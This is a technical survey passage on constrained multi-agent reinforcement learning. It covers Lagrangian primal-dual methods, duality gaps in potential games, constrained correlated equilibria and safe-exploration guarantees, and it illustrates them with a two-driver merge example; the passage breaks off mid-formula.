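### The cost of computing a constrained correlated equilibrium

Chen and colleagues proposed their notion as a tractable substitute for constrained Nash equilibrium. They gave a price-adjusting algorithm that, under a strong Slater condition, would find an approximate equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* concludes the opposite, that finding any constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even approximately and with two players.

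The hardness proof uses safety limits to cancel the mediator's effect. It starts from a game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find and makes a left and a right copy of each player. Limits on the left copies force each to choose its actions with the same frequencies as the matching right copy. The two sides play a zero-sum game, so adding their equilibrium conditions cancels the terms that depend on correlation. The remaining terms depend only on the frequencies, which must form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. Without the limits, a linear program would solve the zero-sum game efficiently.

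The two results are hard to reconcile, and the algorithm's guarantee looks like the weaker one. It applies to a policy drawn at random from the algorithm's rounds. Because the penalty changes between rounds, the policies may meet the safety limit on average but not individually. For instance, the lone driver who faced $q = 0.5$ with a limit of 0.2 would meet it on average by always going in two rounds out of five, but a policy drawn from one of those two rounds causes 0.5 collisions per merge.

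The question matters in practice for online advertising, where automated bidders have budgets and each bidder's spending depends on the others' bids. In games without such limits, agents that learn from their past mistakes in a suitable way move towards correlated equilibrium. The hardness result makes it unlikely that budget-limited learners can always do so quickly. But that result relies on limits that bind some players and not others. Ni and colleagues leave open whether shared constraints avoid the difficulty.

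## Putting a price on violations

The price-adjusting algorithm of Chen and colleagues is a primal-dual method. Such methods replace a safety limit with a price on violations, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and adjust it until the cost meets the limit, so nobody has to guess the price in advance. Theory supports this approach well for a single agent, but part of that theory no longer holds for several agents, even if they all share the same goal.

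### The primal-dual loop

Each round begins with a fixed price $\lambda_k$, usually zero in the first round. The agent then solves the priced problem, in which it receives $r - \lambda_k c$ at each step and has no limit to respect. Next, the algorithm measures the expected cost $C(\pi_k)$ of the resulting policy $\pi_k$. Finally, it raises the price if the cost exceeded the budget $d$ and lowers it otherwise:

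$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The policy is the primal variable and the price is the dual variable. Much of the method's appeal is that the priced problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, so any existing algorithm can solve it. With several limits, each has its own price. A limit that must hold separately in every state needs a price for every state, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes with a neural network.

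The lone driver faces another driver who goes half the time, and may cause at most 0.2 collisions per merge. As before, the lone driver goes at prices below 2 and yields at prices above 2. With $\eta = 1$ and a starting price of zero, the driver goes and causes 0.5 collisions per merge, 0.3 too many, so the price rises by 0.3. After seven such rounds it reaches 2.1. The driver now yields, and the price falls by 0.2. If the driver also yields when indifferent, the price then cycles through 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. The driver goes at 1.9 and 1.8, which is two rounds in five, and so averages 0.2 collisions per merge and a payoff of 2.4, the highest the budget allows.

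*CSPO* points out that the price also records past violations. If the price starts at zero, the total excess cost over $K$ rounds is at most $\lambda_K/\eta$, so the average excess is at most $\lambda_K/(\eta K)$. This average shrinks towards zero if the price stays bounded, which it does if a high enough price always pushes the agent strictly below its limit. Under conditions of this kind, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour meets its limits in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times $\eta$. A smaller step size $\eta$ reduces that shortfall but slows the price's initial rise. With $\eta = 0.1$, the lone driver would go for 67 rounds before yielding once.

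### Why the price works for one agent

For any price, the priced problem gives an upper bound on what the agent can earn within its limit. The bound is the dual function

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\,\{V(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)\}.$$

A policy within the budget has $C(\pi) \le d$, so its priced value is at least $V(\pi)$. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore never below $P^*$, the best value under the constraint. The lowest of these bounds, $D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$, is the value that the best price suggests, and the duality gap is $D^* - P^*$. For the lone driver,

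$$D(\lambda) = 2 + 0.2\lambda + \max(0,\ 1 - 0.5\lambda),$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 2$. Its value there is 2.4, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for all single-agent problems with bounded rewards and at least one policy strictly inside the limits. As in the linear program for a known model, they describe a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, so reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between theirs. The curve of best reward against budget is therefore concave, meaning it never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

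At any budget above the minimum, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and never goes below it. The slope of that line is the right price for that budget. The lone driver's curve is $2 + 2d$ up to a budget of 0.5, so its slope is 2, which is the price the loop settled around.

In practice the policy is often a neural network, which can only approximate some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state could grow to 0.1. The theorem also assumes fixed rules for how the environment responds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies an agent that prepares for the worst of several possible environments.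 A gap can appear in that setting even though only one agent is learning.

### A duality gap between two independent agents

Markov potential games seem to be the easiest setting in which to extend the method to several agents. In such a game, when one agent alone changes its policy, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as the potential, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy. These games include all games with a shared reward and some competitive games, such as models of traffic congestion. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, proved that a joint policy that maximises the potential within a common limit is a generalized Nash equilibrium. They also showed that the game remains a potential game when every agent is charged the same price, and good algorithms exist for potential games.

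They then gave a small game in which pricing fails. Two players receive the same reward, and their budget is one half.

| | Player 2 chooses action 1 | Player 2 chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses action 1 | reward 3; cost 0 | reward 2; cost 0 |
| Player 1 chooses action 2 | reward 2; cost 0 | reward 4; cost 1 |

Let the players independently choose action 2 with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Their expected reward is $3 - x - y + 3xy$ and their expected cost is $xy$. For a given cost, the reward is highest when $x + y$ is smallest, which means $x = y$. Using the whole budget gives $x = y = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$ and a reward of $4.5 - \sqrt 2 \approx 3.09$. This is slightly better than always choosing action 1, which earns 3.

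At a price of $\lambda$, the players maximise

$$3 - x - y + (3-\lambda)\,xy + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

This is linear in each player's probability when the other's is fixed, so some pair of definite actions always achieves the highest score. The pair (1,1) scores $3 + \lambda/2$ and (2,2) scores $4 - \lambda/2$, while mismatched actions score only $2 + \lambda/2$. The larger of the first two scores is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5. This is the dual value, and the gap is $\sqrt 2 - 1 \approx 0.41$.

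At the best price, (1,1) uses none of the budget and (2,2) uses twice the limit. Alatur and colleagues warn that solving the dual problem can return an unsafe policy. The lone driver's best policy was among those that tied at the right price. But here the best independent policy scores 3.09, while (1,1) and (2,2) both score 3.5, so no tie-breaking rule could find it.

The players would earn the missing 0.41 if they could toss a coin together and play (1,1) on heads and (2,2) on tails. Their expected reward would be exactly 3.5 and their expected cost exactly one half.

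| Budget | Best reward, independent policies | Best reward, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

Plotted against the budget, the values in the shared-coin column form a straight line whose slope, 1, is the best price. The values in the independent column stay flat until the budget reaches 4/9 and then curve upwards, below that line. The gap is the vertical distance between the line and the curve, which here is the value of coordination.

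The same reasoning applies to every game with a shared reward in which some coordinated policy stays strictly within the limits. Once a price replaces the limit, a group can reach the best priced value without randomising, and so without a shared coin. This makes the dual value the same with or without coordination. A group that can coordinate is in effect one agent with many joint actions, so its duality gap is zero by Paternain and colleagues' theorem. The dual value therefore equals the best reward the group could get by coordinating within the limits.

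This affects cooperative methods as well as competitive ones. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained cooperative agents under joint limits by putting a price on violations. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge this line of work's good experimental results but find no theoretical guarantees for it.

Running the loop on the counterexample still produces a kind of coordination, because the changing price acts as a public signal. If the players find the best joint action in each round, they choose (2,2) when the price is below 1 and (1,1) when it is above. These choices move the price by equal amounts in opposite directions, so in the long run the players use both equally often, with an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 0.5. If each player instead averages its own policy over the rounds and then plays independently, each chooses action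 2 half the time. The average cost drops to 0.25, but the average reward drops to 2.75, below the 3 they could get by never using action 2.

### Pricing collisions at the merge

Suppose each collision at the merge reduces both drivers' payoffs by $\lambda$, and the common limit is again 0.25. If driver 2 goes with probability $q$, driver 1 gains $1 - \lambda q$ by going instead of yielding. This gives the following equilibria.

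| Price | Equilibrium of the priced game | Collision rate | Payoffs before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both go | 1 | 2, 2 |
| Above 1 | Driver 1 goes, driver 2 yields | 0 | 4, 1 |
| Above 1 | Driver 2 goes, driver 1 yields | 0 | 1, 4 |
| Above 1 | Each goes with probability $1/\lambda$ | $1/\lambda^2$ | $3 - 1/\lambda$ each |

For prices $\lambda$ above 1, the only mixed equilibrium that uses exactly the budget is at $\lambda = 2$, where each driver goes half the time. At $\lambda = 1$, one driver can always go while the other is indifferent. This allows the unequal equilibrium $(1, 0.25)$, but also one in which the drivers collide at every merge.

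The loop's behavior depends on which equilibrium the solver returns. If the solver always returns the mixture, the collision rate is above the limit at prices between 1 and 2 and below it at higher prices, so a price updated in small steps settles at 2. But drivers who learn by small improvements tend to move away from the mixture. If driver 2 goes with probability slightly below $1/\lambda$, driver 1 gains by going more often, which makes going less attractive for driver 2. Eventually one driver goes and the other yields.

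In that case, the price cycles. With $\eta = 0.4$ and a price of 0.95, both drivers go, and the price jumps to 1.25. In each of the next three rounds, one driver yields, and the price falls to 1.15, then 1.05, then back to 0.95. Both go in one round out of four, so the average collision rate is exactly 0.25. If driver 1 has priority in the other three rounds, the average payoffs are 3.5 and 1.25, the same as in the equilibrium $(1, 0.25)$. If the drivers share the priority equally, each averages 2.375.

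This cycle occurs because the priced game has several equilibria, and most of them don't use the budget exactly. The merge is a potential game with $\Phi = p + q$, because a driver's payoff rises one for one with its own probability of going. The highest potential within the limit is 1.25, at either lopsided equilibrium. The dual value is also 1.25, so there is no duality gap.

Maximising the potential isn't a sensible goal for the drivers as a group either. Their total payoff is $6 - p - q$, which is 6 minus the potential, so maximising the potential selects the equilibria with the lowest total payoff. The potential accounts for what each driver gains by changing its own behaviour, but not for the harm that change does to the other driver.

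### Limits that hold only on average

The four-round cycle and the even split both produce a collision in a quarter of all merges. If a round is one merge, few people would care about the difference. But a round could be a week of traffic between updates to the drivers' software. Under the cycle, every merge would then end in a collision for one week, followed by three weeks with no collisions.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. Soft violation lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, while hard violation counts only the excess. Over one cycle at the merge, the soft violation is $0.75 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0$, but the hard violation is 0.75. The even split has zero violation by either measure. Soft violation suits advertising budgets and average power use, where using less tomorrow can make up for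 using more today, but it makes little sense for crashes. Even a bound on total hard violation allows individual unsafe episodes during learning, a limitation the paper notes in its own guarantees. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* studies a stricter kind of limit for several agents, in which the accumulated cost must stay within the budget throughout play.

The cycling also makes it hard to decide what to deploy. Stopping the lone driver's loop at an arbitrary round gives a 40% chance of a driver who always goes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by continuing to update the price after deployment. Their agent takes the price as an extra input and learns during training how to act at every price, so its behaviour changes as soon as the price does. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All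 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

Violations last longer when the policy changes only gradually as the price moves. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simpler monitoring task, the agent changed its behaviour about 8,000 trial runs after the price crossed the threshold. Meanwhile, the price kept rising and the violation continued.

A single agent can also escape the cycle by regularisation, which adds a small term that smooths the solution. Suppose the lone driver gets a bonus of 0.1 times its policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. Its probability of going then falls smoothly as the price rises and reaches 0.4 at a price of about 2.08, so one fixed policy meets the limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) use regularisation to obtain guarantees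 for the final policy instead of an average.

Smoothing the price as well causes a small violation. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the regularised solution violates each binding limit by exactly $\mu$ times its price, where $\mu$ is the strength of the smoothing. With $\mu = 0.01$ and a price near 2, the lone driver would cause 0.22 collisions per merge instead of 0.2, so the designer would have to set a slightly tighter budget. These results cover one agent. At the merge, a little smoothing would barely move either of the lopsided equilibria.

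### Pricing one agent's deviations at a time

Chen and colleagues' result of a zero duality gap for games is consistent with the counterexample because it concerns a different problem. They fix a joint policy and ask how much one agent could gain by modifying its recommended actions within its limits while the others follow theirs. Only one agent deviates, so no coordination is needed. They prove that the random modifications available to that agent produce a convex set of distributions over episodes. The gap is then zero for every joint policy, provided that each agent can always restore strict safety for itself.

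In their algorithm, each agent has its own prices. In every round, a standard solver finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the priced game, and each agent's prices then move according to its own violations. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs the policy of one round drawn at random. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected gain from a permitted deviation is at most

$$\frac{2(HR)^2}{\sqrt T} + \epsilon,$$

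where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $R$ measures the size of the quantities under constraint and $\epsilon$ is the solver's error. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds.

They state the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the expected violation, counting only the excess over the limit. This can't hold in general. The lone driver satisfies the assumptions but exceeds the limit by 0.3 in two rounds out of five, so the expected excess stays near 0.12 however large $T$ is. Only the soft violation vanishes. Gains and losses also cancel in the bound on deviations. In the rounds where the driver yields, it could gain 0.4 from a permitted change. In the rounds where it goes, even the best permitted change would lose 0.6, because breaking the limit gives a higher reward than respecting it. The average over all rounds is zero, although the driver doesn't have the right policy in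 any of them.

A fresh public draw before every merge works better than a single draw. In the four-round cycle with shared priority, it results in both drivers going in a quarter of merges and each driver going alone in three eighths. This is the same distribution as a coin toss between the two lopsided equilibria, which is a constrained correlated equilibrium. The fresh draw works here because the price hardly moves from 1. If prices swing widely, an agent may be able to profit without raising its average cost, by taking on more cost in high-price rounds, where each unit of cost brings more reward, and less in low-price rounds. The method doesn't guarantee that prices settle, which is consistent with the evidence that constrained correlated equilibria are hard to compute.

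*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hakami and Dehghan, 2015) had earlier proposed a method in which a referee recommends actions and each agent has one price. The method adjusts the agents' play fastest, their estimates of future reward more slowly and the prices slowest of all, so the slower quantities stay almost fixed while the faster ones adjust. The paper tests the method on a wireless network. Part of the motivation was that correlated equilibria can give every agent a higher reward than any Nash equilibrium.

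Chen and colleagues object that this method defines equilibrium by the priced game, which isn't the same as equilibrium under the original limits. In the merge, "driver 1 goes, driver 2 yields" is an equilibrium of the priced game at a price of 3. But under the actual limit of 0.25, driver 2 could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.25 by going a quarter of the time.

### Treating the whole sequence as the solution

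Another approach lets the policies keep changing and treats their sequence as the equilibrium. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, the agents solve the priced game, simulate it to estimate their costs, adjust the prices and repeat. The resulting policies converge to a nonstationary Nash equilibrium, in which the agents' behaviour depends on time, and feasibility and profit both refer to the whole sequence of policies.

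In the four-round cycle at the merge, for example, neither driver can go more often without pushing the average collision rate above a quarter, so neither can gain by deviating within the limit. However, the agents must solve a new game in every round, and all of them must keep updating their prices for as long as they interact. The approach suits limits on long-run averages but does not prevent violations in any particular round.

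An earlier version of the method handled only limits common to all agents. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent its own multipliers, which it updates from what it observes locally. Agents then don't have to agree on a price, but the result can be very unequal. In the earlier example, driver 1's limit is 0.24 collisions per merge and driver 2's is 0.25. Both prices rise with the same collisions, but driver 2's falls behind by $0.01\eta$ every round. Eventually it reaches zero and driver 2 always goes. Driver 1's price keeps hovering around 1, so driver 1 goes in 24% of rounds, which gives the game's only equilibrium.

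Researchers have also applied Lagrangian methods to zero-sum games. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, studies a game in which a joint constraint links two opponents.

### Potential games with a shared limit

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, study the same setting as the counterexample but reach the opposite conclusion, stating that the duality gap is zero if every agent can always restore strict safety for itself, whatever the others do. Their algorithm alternates between finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of the priced game and updating a common price. It then picks the policy from one round at random, and can give later rounds more weight to reduce the influence of the early rounds, when the price is first climbing.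 They state that both the gain from deviating and the excess over the limit shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, or slightly faster with the weighting. Unlike some alternatives, the algorithm doesn't need a safe policy to start from.

The counterexample meets their condition, since either player can bring the cost to zero, one half below the budget, by choosing action 1. But the gap is 0.41, so the theorem is false for independent policies.

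The error is in the step that makes the single-agent proof work. Feng and colleagues write the potential and the cost as linear functions of the distribution over what happens in an episode, and they assume that the set of possible distributions is convex. This holds for agents who can coordinate but not for independent agents. For example, "always (1,1)" and "always (2,2)" are both independent policies, but no pair of independent policies produces an even mixture of the two.

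The bound on violations fails in the same game. If the solver returns the joint action that maximizes the priced reward, the loop alternates between (2,2), which exceeds the limit by one half, and (1,1), which has zero cost. The expected excess in a uniformly drawn round is 0.25, however long the algorithm runs. The proof compares the prices in the loop with a reference price. One step requires this reference price to be the same in all rounds, but a later step chooses it separately for each round, based on whether that round broke the limit. With a constant reference price, the proof bounds only the soft violation.

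Feng and colleagues' test for the safety condition remains useful. For each agent, it sets up a zero-sum game in which that agent minimises the cost and all the others, acting as a single opponent, maximise it. If the value of every game is below the limit, each agent can keep the group safe whatever the others do, and the smallest gap between a game's value and the limit is the safety margin. At the merge, a driver who yields guarantees a collision rate of zero, so the margin is the full limit of 0.25. Two-player zero-sum games have efficient solvers, so the test is practical even where the constrained equilibrium is hard to find.

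Some methods for potential games put no price on violations. Alatur and colleagues have the agents take turns, so that each faces a single-agent problem with a hard limit. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all agents learn at once, each seeing only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. Each update keeps the agents close to their current policies and switches between improving the objective and reducing the cost. Jordan and colleagues prove that this reaches an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium under technical conditions on the constraint. Their proof requires every agent to face the same cost, and they leave costs that differ between agents for future work.

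## Learning an unknown game without breaking the limit

Taking turns keeps a group within its limit only if each agent can tell beforehand whether a new policy would break that limit. In an unknown game, agents have to find this out by acting, which can itself do harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore defines safe exploration as requiring every policy that an agent tries along the way to be safe, as well as its final one.

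A lone agent can use statistics to learn an unknown game without breaking its limit. Suppose driver 1 has a budget of 0.2 collisions per merge but doesn't know how often driver 2 goes. Without data, driver 1 has to assume that driver 2 might always go, so it can go at most 20% of the time. It then watches 100 merges, and driver 2 goes in 50 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, driver 2's rate is below 62% with 95% confidence, so driver 1 can raise its own rate to 32%. If driver 2 still goes half the time after 10,000 merges, the bound falls to 51% and driver 1 can go 39% of the time, close to the 40% it would choose if it knew driver 2's true rate.

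Now suppose driver 2 starts to go every time. The collision rate jumps to 0.39, nearly twice the budget. After another 1,000 merges, driver 1 still estimates that driver 2 goes only 55% of the time, because it pools the new merges with its large earlier sample. This estimate is reliable only if driver 2's behaviour is fixed, but rivals who are learning change all the time, and each change affects both a policy's reward and whether it is safe.

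With one agent, a safety limit need not slow learning. Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that an agent that may slightly exceed its limit needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This number of episodes matches the known minimum for learning without a limit.

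### Regret and violation

Learning theory judges an algorithm by running totals. If $V^*$ is the best value within the limit and $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, the totals after $T$ rounds are

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^* - V(\pi_t)\big), \qquad \text{Violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t) - d\big).$$

A typical guarantee is that both totals grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, so their averages per round shrink towards zero. But both totals can be low even when some rounds are bad. Suppose driver 2 goes half the time, so driver 1's best permitted payoff is 2.4, and driver 1 learns as follows.

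| Round | Driver 1 goes | Collision rate | Excess over 0.2 | Payoff | Shortfall from 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | +0.3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | −0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.5 | +0.3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | −0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 | −0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |

Regret and violation are both zero, although driver 1 breaks the limit twice and has the right policy only once. The safe rounds offset the unsafe ones, and the extra payoff from breaking the limit offsets the losses from too much caution. Counting only the positive entries gives a hard violation of 0.6 and a regret of 1.2.

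Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reject this kind of cancellation as unsafe in practice. Their single-agent algorithm keeps both totals on the order of $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes without relying on cancellation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also proves last-iterate convergence for one agent, meaning that the policies themselves converge, not just their average.

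A bound of $\sqrt T$ on hard violation still permits a total excess of 100 over 10,000 rounds, so a driver could exceed the limit by 0.3 in each of the first 333 rounds. Only a guarantee that holds in every round rules this out.

### Which competitive games have a potential

For several agents, the best per-round guarantees are for potential games. When a player in such a game switches actions to improve its own reward, the potential $\Phi$ rises by the same amount, so a series of improvements can never return to its starting point. Matching pennies has no potential because its improvements can form a cycle. If both players show heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, and player 1 then gains 2 by switching as well. Two more switches, each gaining 2 for the player who switches, bring both players back to heads. A potential would have to rise by 8 over this cycle and also return to its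 original value, which is impossible.

The main competitive games that have a potential are congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads and their payoffs depend on how many others choose the same ones. Jordan and Kamgarpour also mention Cournot competition, an economic model in which rival firms decide how much to produce.

Jordan and colleagues give the example of factories that choose between clean and dirty production. Each factory earns 2 per round from clean production and 4 from dirty, but all pay a tax of 4 if any of them chose dirty in the previous round. Clean production means low volume, so limiting how often the factories choose it keeps total output up. Their other example is a market in which small electricity producers sell to the same grid.

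### Improving one player at a time

Alatur and colleagues call their turn-taking algorithm CA-CMPG, short for coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games. In its basic form, the players know the rules of the game.

1. The players adopt a joint policy that they know to be within every limit.
2. Each player looks for its best new policy that keeps the group within the limits while everyone else's policy stays the same. The solution may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon/2$.
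3. The group compares the players' gains and adopts only the change with the largest gain, provided that it exceeds $\varepsilon/2$.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$.

When the algorithm stops, no player has a permitted change worth more than $\varepsilon$, so the result is an approximate generalized Nash equilibrium.

The limits hold throughout because step 2 tests each change against the policies that the others will still be using after step 3. If the group adopted two changes at once, this test would no longer guarantee safety. For example, two drivers who each find it safe to always go would collide at every merge. Step 2 is also a single-agent problem, so it has no duality gap. However, the solver must return a policy fully within the limits. Alatur and colleagues warn that if the solver tolerated small violations, the algorithm could get stuck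 at an unsafe policy.

The process ends because each adopted change raises the potential $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and $\Phi$ can rise only so far. With $n$ players, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it can rise by at most $nH$ from its starting value. There are therefore at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, which is 80 for two players, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Suppose both drivers at the merge start by yielding, with a common limit of 0.25. Either could gain 1 by always going. If driver 1 wins the tie, it always goes, and driver 2 can then gain 0.25 by going a quarter of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, the algorithm adopts this change too and stops. The limit has held in every round, but driver 2's payoff has fallen from 3 to 1.25, while driver 1's has risen from 3 to 3.5. If they had started at the even split instead, neither could have improved,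 and both would have kept 2.5. The final payoffs therefore depend on the safe starting policy and the tie-break.

A group with a single limit can find a safe starting policy by acting as one agent that minimises the cost. Some deterministic joint policy achieves the minimum, and each player can carry out its own part without a shared signal. With several limits, finding a safe starting policy can be intractable.

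Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on two agents who cross a four-by-four grid in six steps and may collide at most 0.1 times on average. Over 20 runs, the agents began without collisions and ended close to the limit, where neither could improve. Solving the penalized problem directly could return a policy under which they always collide once. The algorithm also converged in a congestion game with eight agents. In both tests the agents knew the transitions in advance, so the results support the turn-taking but provide little evidence about learning.

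### What safe learning costs in samples

When the players know the rewards and costs but not the transitions, they have to estimate the effect of each change from samples. Alatur and colleagues give one bound for players who have a simulator and another for players who have to learn by acting. Without constants and logarithms, the leading terms are

$$\frac{n\,S\,H^8 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2} \ \text{ with a simulator}, \qquad \frac{n\,S^2 H^{10} \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5 c^2} \ \text{ without one}.$$

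Here $A_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. The margin $\zeta$ is how far below the limit any player can bring the cost, whatever the others do, as in the strong Slater condition. The simulator can produce a next state for any state and action, so players can try dangerous actions without harm. Without a simulator, each player needs a starting policy whose cost is at least $c$ below the limit every time that player's turn comes. The player then explores as driver 1 did at first, with optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost.

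For a game with two players, two actions each, ten states, ten steps, margins of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the highest possible reward), the formulas give 32 billion samples with a simulator and 32 trillion without one. Collecting them would take nine hours with a simulator that produces a million samples a second, and a million years with two robots that take one step a second.

These are upper bounds, and real learning may need far fewer samples, but the growth rates are still discouraging. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 8 with a simulator and by 32 without one. Doubling the episode length multiplies it by 256 with a simulator and by 1,024 without one. Both bounds also cover only one limit, because the single-agent solvers they rely on handle only one.

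### Learning at the same time

Jordan and colleagues' method doesn't require the agents to take turns, but its bound on the number of samples is even worse. The bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 128. The theorem guarantees that some policy during the run is an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that policies during the run may also break the limit. In the factory example, with up to eight factories, the learned policies approximately met the output requirement.

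Jordan and Kamgarpour's own algorithm keeps every round within the limit. Each player adds a logarithmic barrier to its payoff and climbs the slope of

$$V_i(x) + \eta\,\log\big(d - C(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the joint strategy and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The added term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Since all players add the same term, the game still has a potential. The steps shrink as the remaining margin shrinks, so that the players' simultaneous moves can use up at most half of it.

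With $\eta = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.25, two drivers who start out equally likely to go both become more likely to go, until each goes about 45% of the time and they collide in about 20% of merges. A weaker barrier would bring them closer to the limit. But if one driver starts out slightly more likely to go, the barrier pushes harder against the other, and the difference grows until the first driver always goes and the other goes 15% of the time.

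Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that players reach an approximate equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for similar games without a common limit. In a simulation, five players sent traffic through a network with capacity limits on two links and stayed within both limits in every round. Among the recent results, this is the strongest on per-round safety with simultaneous learning. But it covers only single-round potential games, and players must start from a safe point and know the exact slopes of their payoffs and the common cost.

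*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* needs much less information. Each player sees only its own payoff and the value of the common constraint, and the strategies themselves converge. The error shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If players can evaluate their payoffs at a second point in each round, the error shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes about 4 times as many. But the limit affects play only through a price, so players may break it while they learn. The constraints must also be linear, which rules out a limit on $pq$ at the merge.

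For zero-sum games, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) obtains a convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$ when players observe only the results of the actions they play. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends this rate to players who choose from general convex sets. In both papers, the actions allowed to one player don't depend on what the other does, so neither result covers a shared safety limit.

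### Zero-sum games with a common budget

Zero-sum games generally have no potential, so *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* relies on a different structure. Two players compete over a single reward, and the sum of their costs must stay within a budget $b$. Each player has a separate state that depends only on its own actions. Two firms that run separate plants under a joint emissions cap would fit this model.

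The method describes each player's policy by its occupancy measure, $q_1(x,a)$ or $q_2(y,b')$, the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action during an episode. The expected reward and the constraint are then

$$\sum q_1(x,a)\,q_2(y,b')\,r(x,y,a,b') \quad\text{and}\quad \sum q_1(x,a)\,g(x,a) + \sum q_2(y,b')\,h(y,b') \le b,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the players' costs. With the opponent fixed, both are linear in a player's own measure. Because neither player affects the other's state, each can choose its measure from a convex set of its own, apart from the common budget.

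After each episode, the players estimate their transitions from how many times they have tried each action in each state. They keep every model that is plausible given these counts, and this set shrinks as they collect more data. Each player then picks a measure as if the most favourable model were true, which leads it to try actions it has rarely taken. A single multiplier, adjusted after each episode as in the primal-dual loop, penalises both players for their costs.

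Over $T$ episodes, regret and violation are both at most on the order of

$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T(|A|+|B|)},$$

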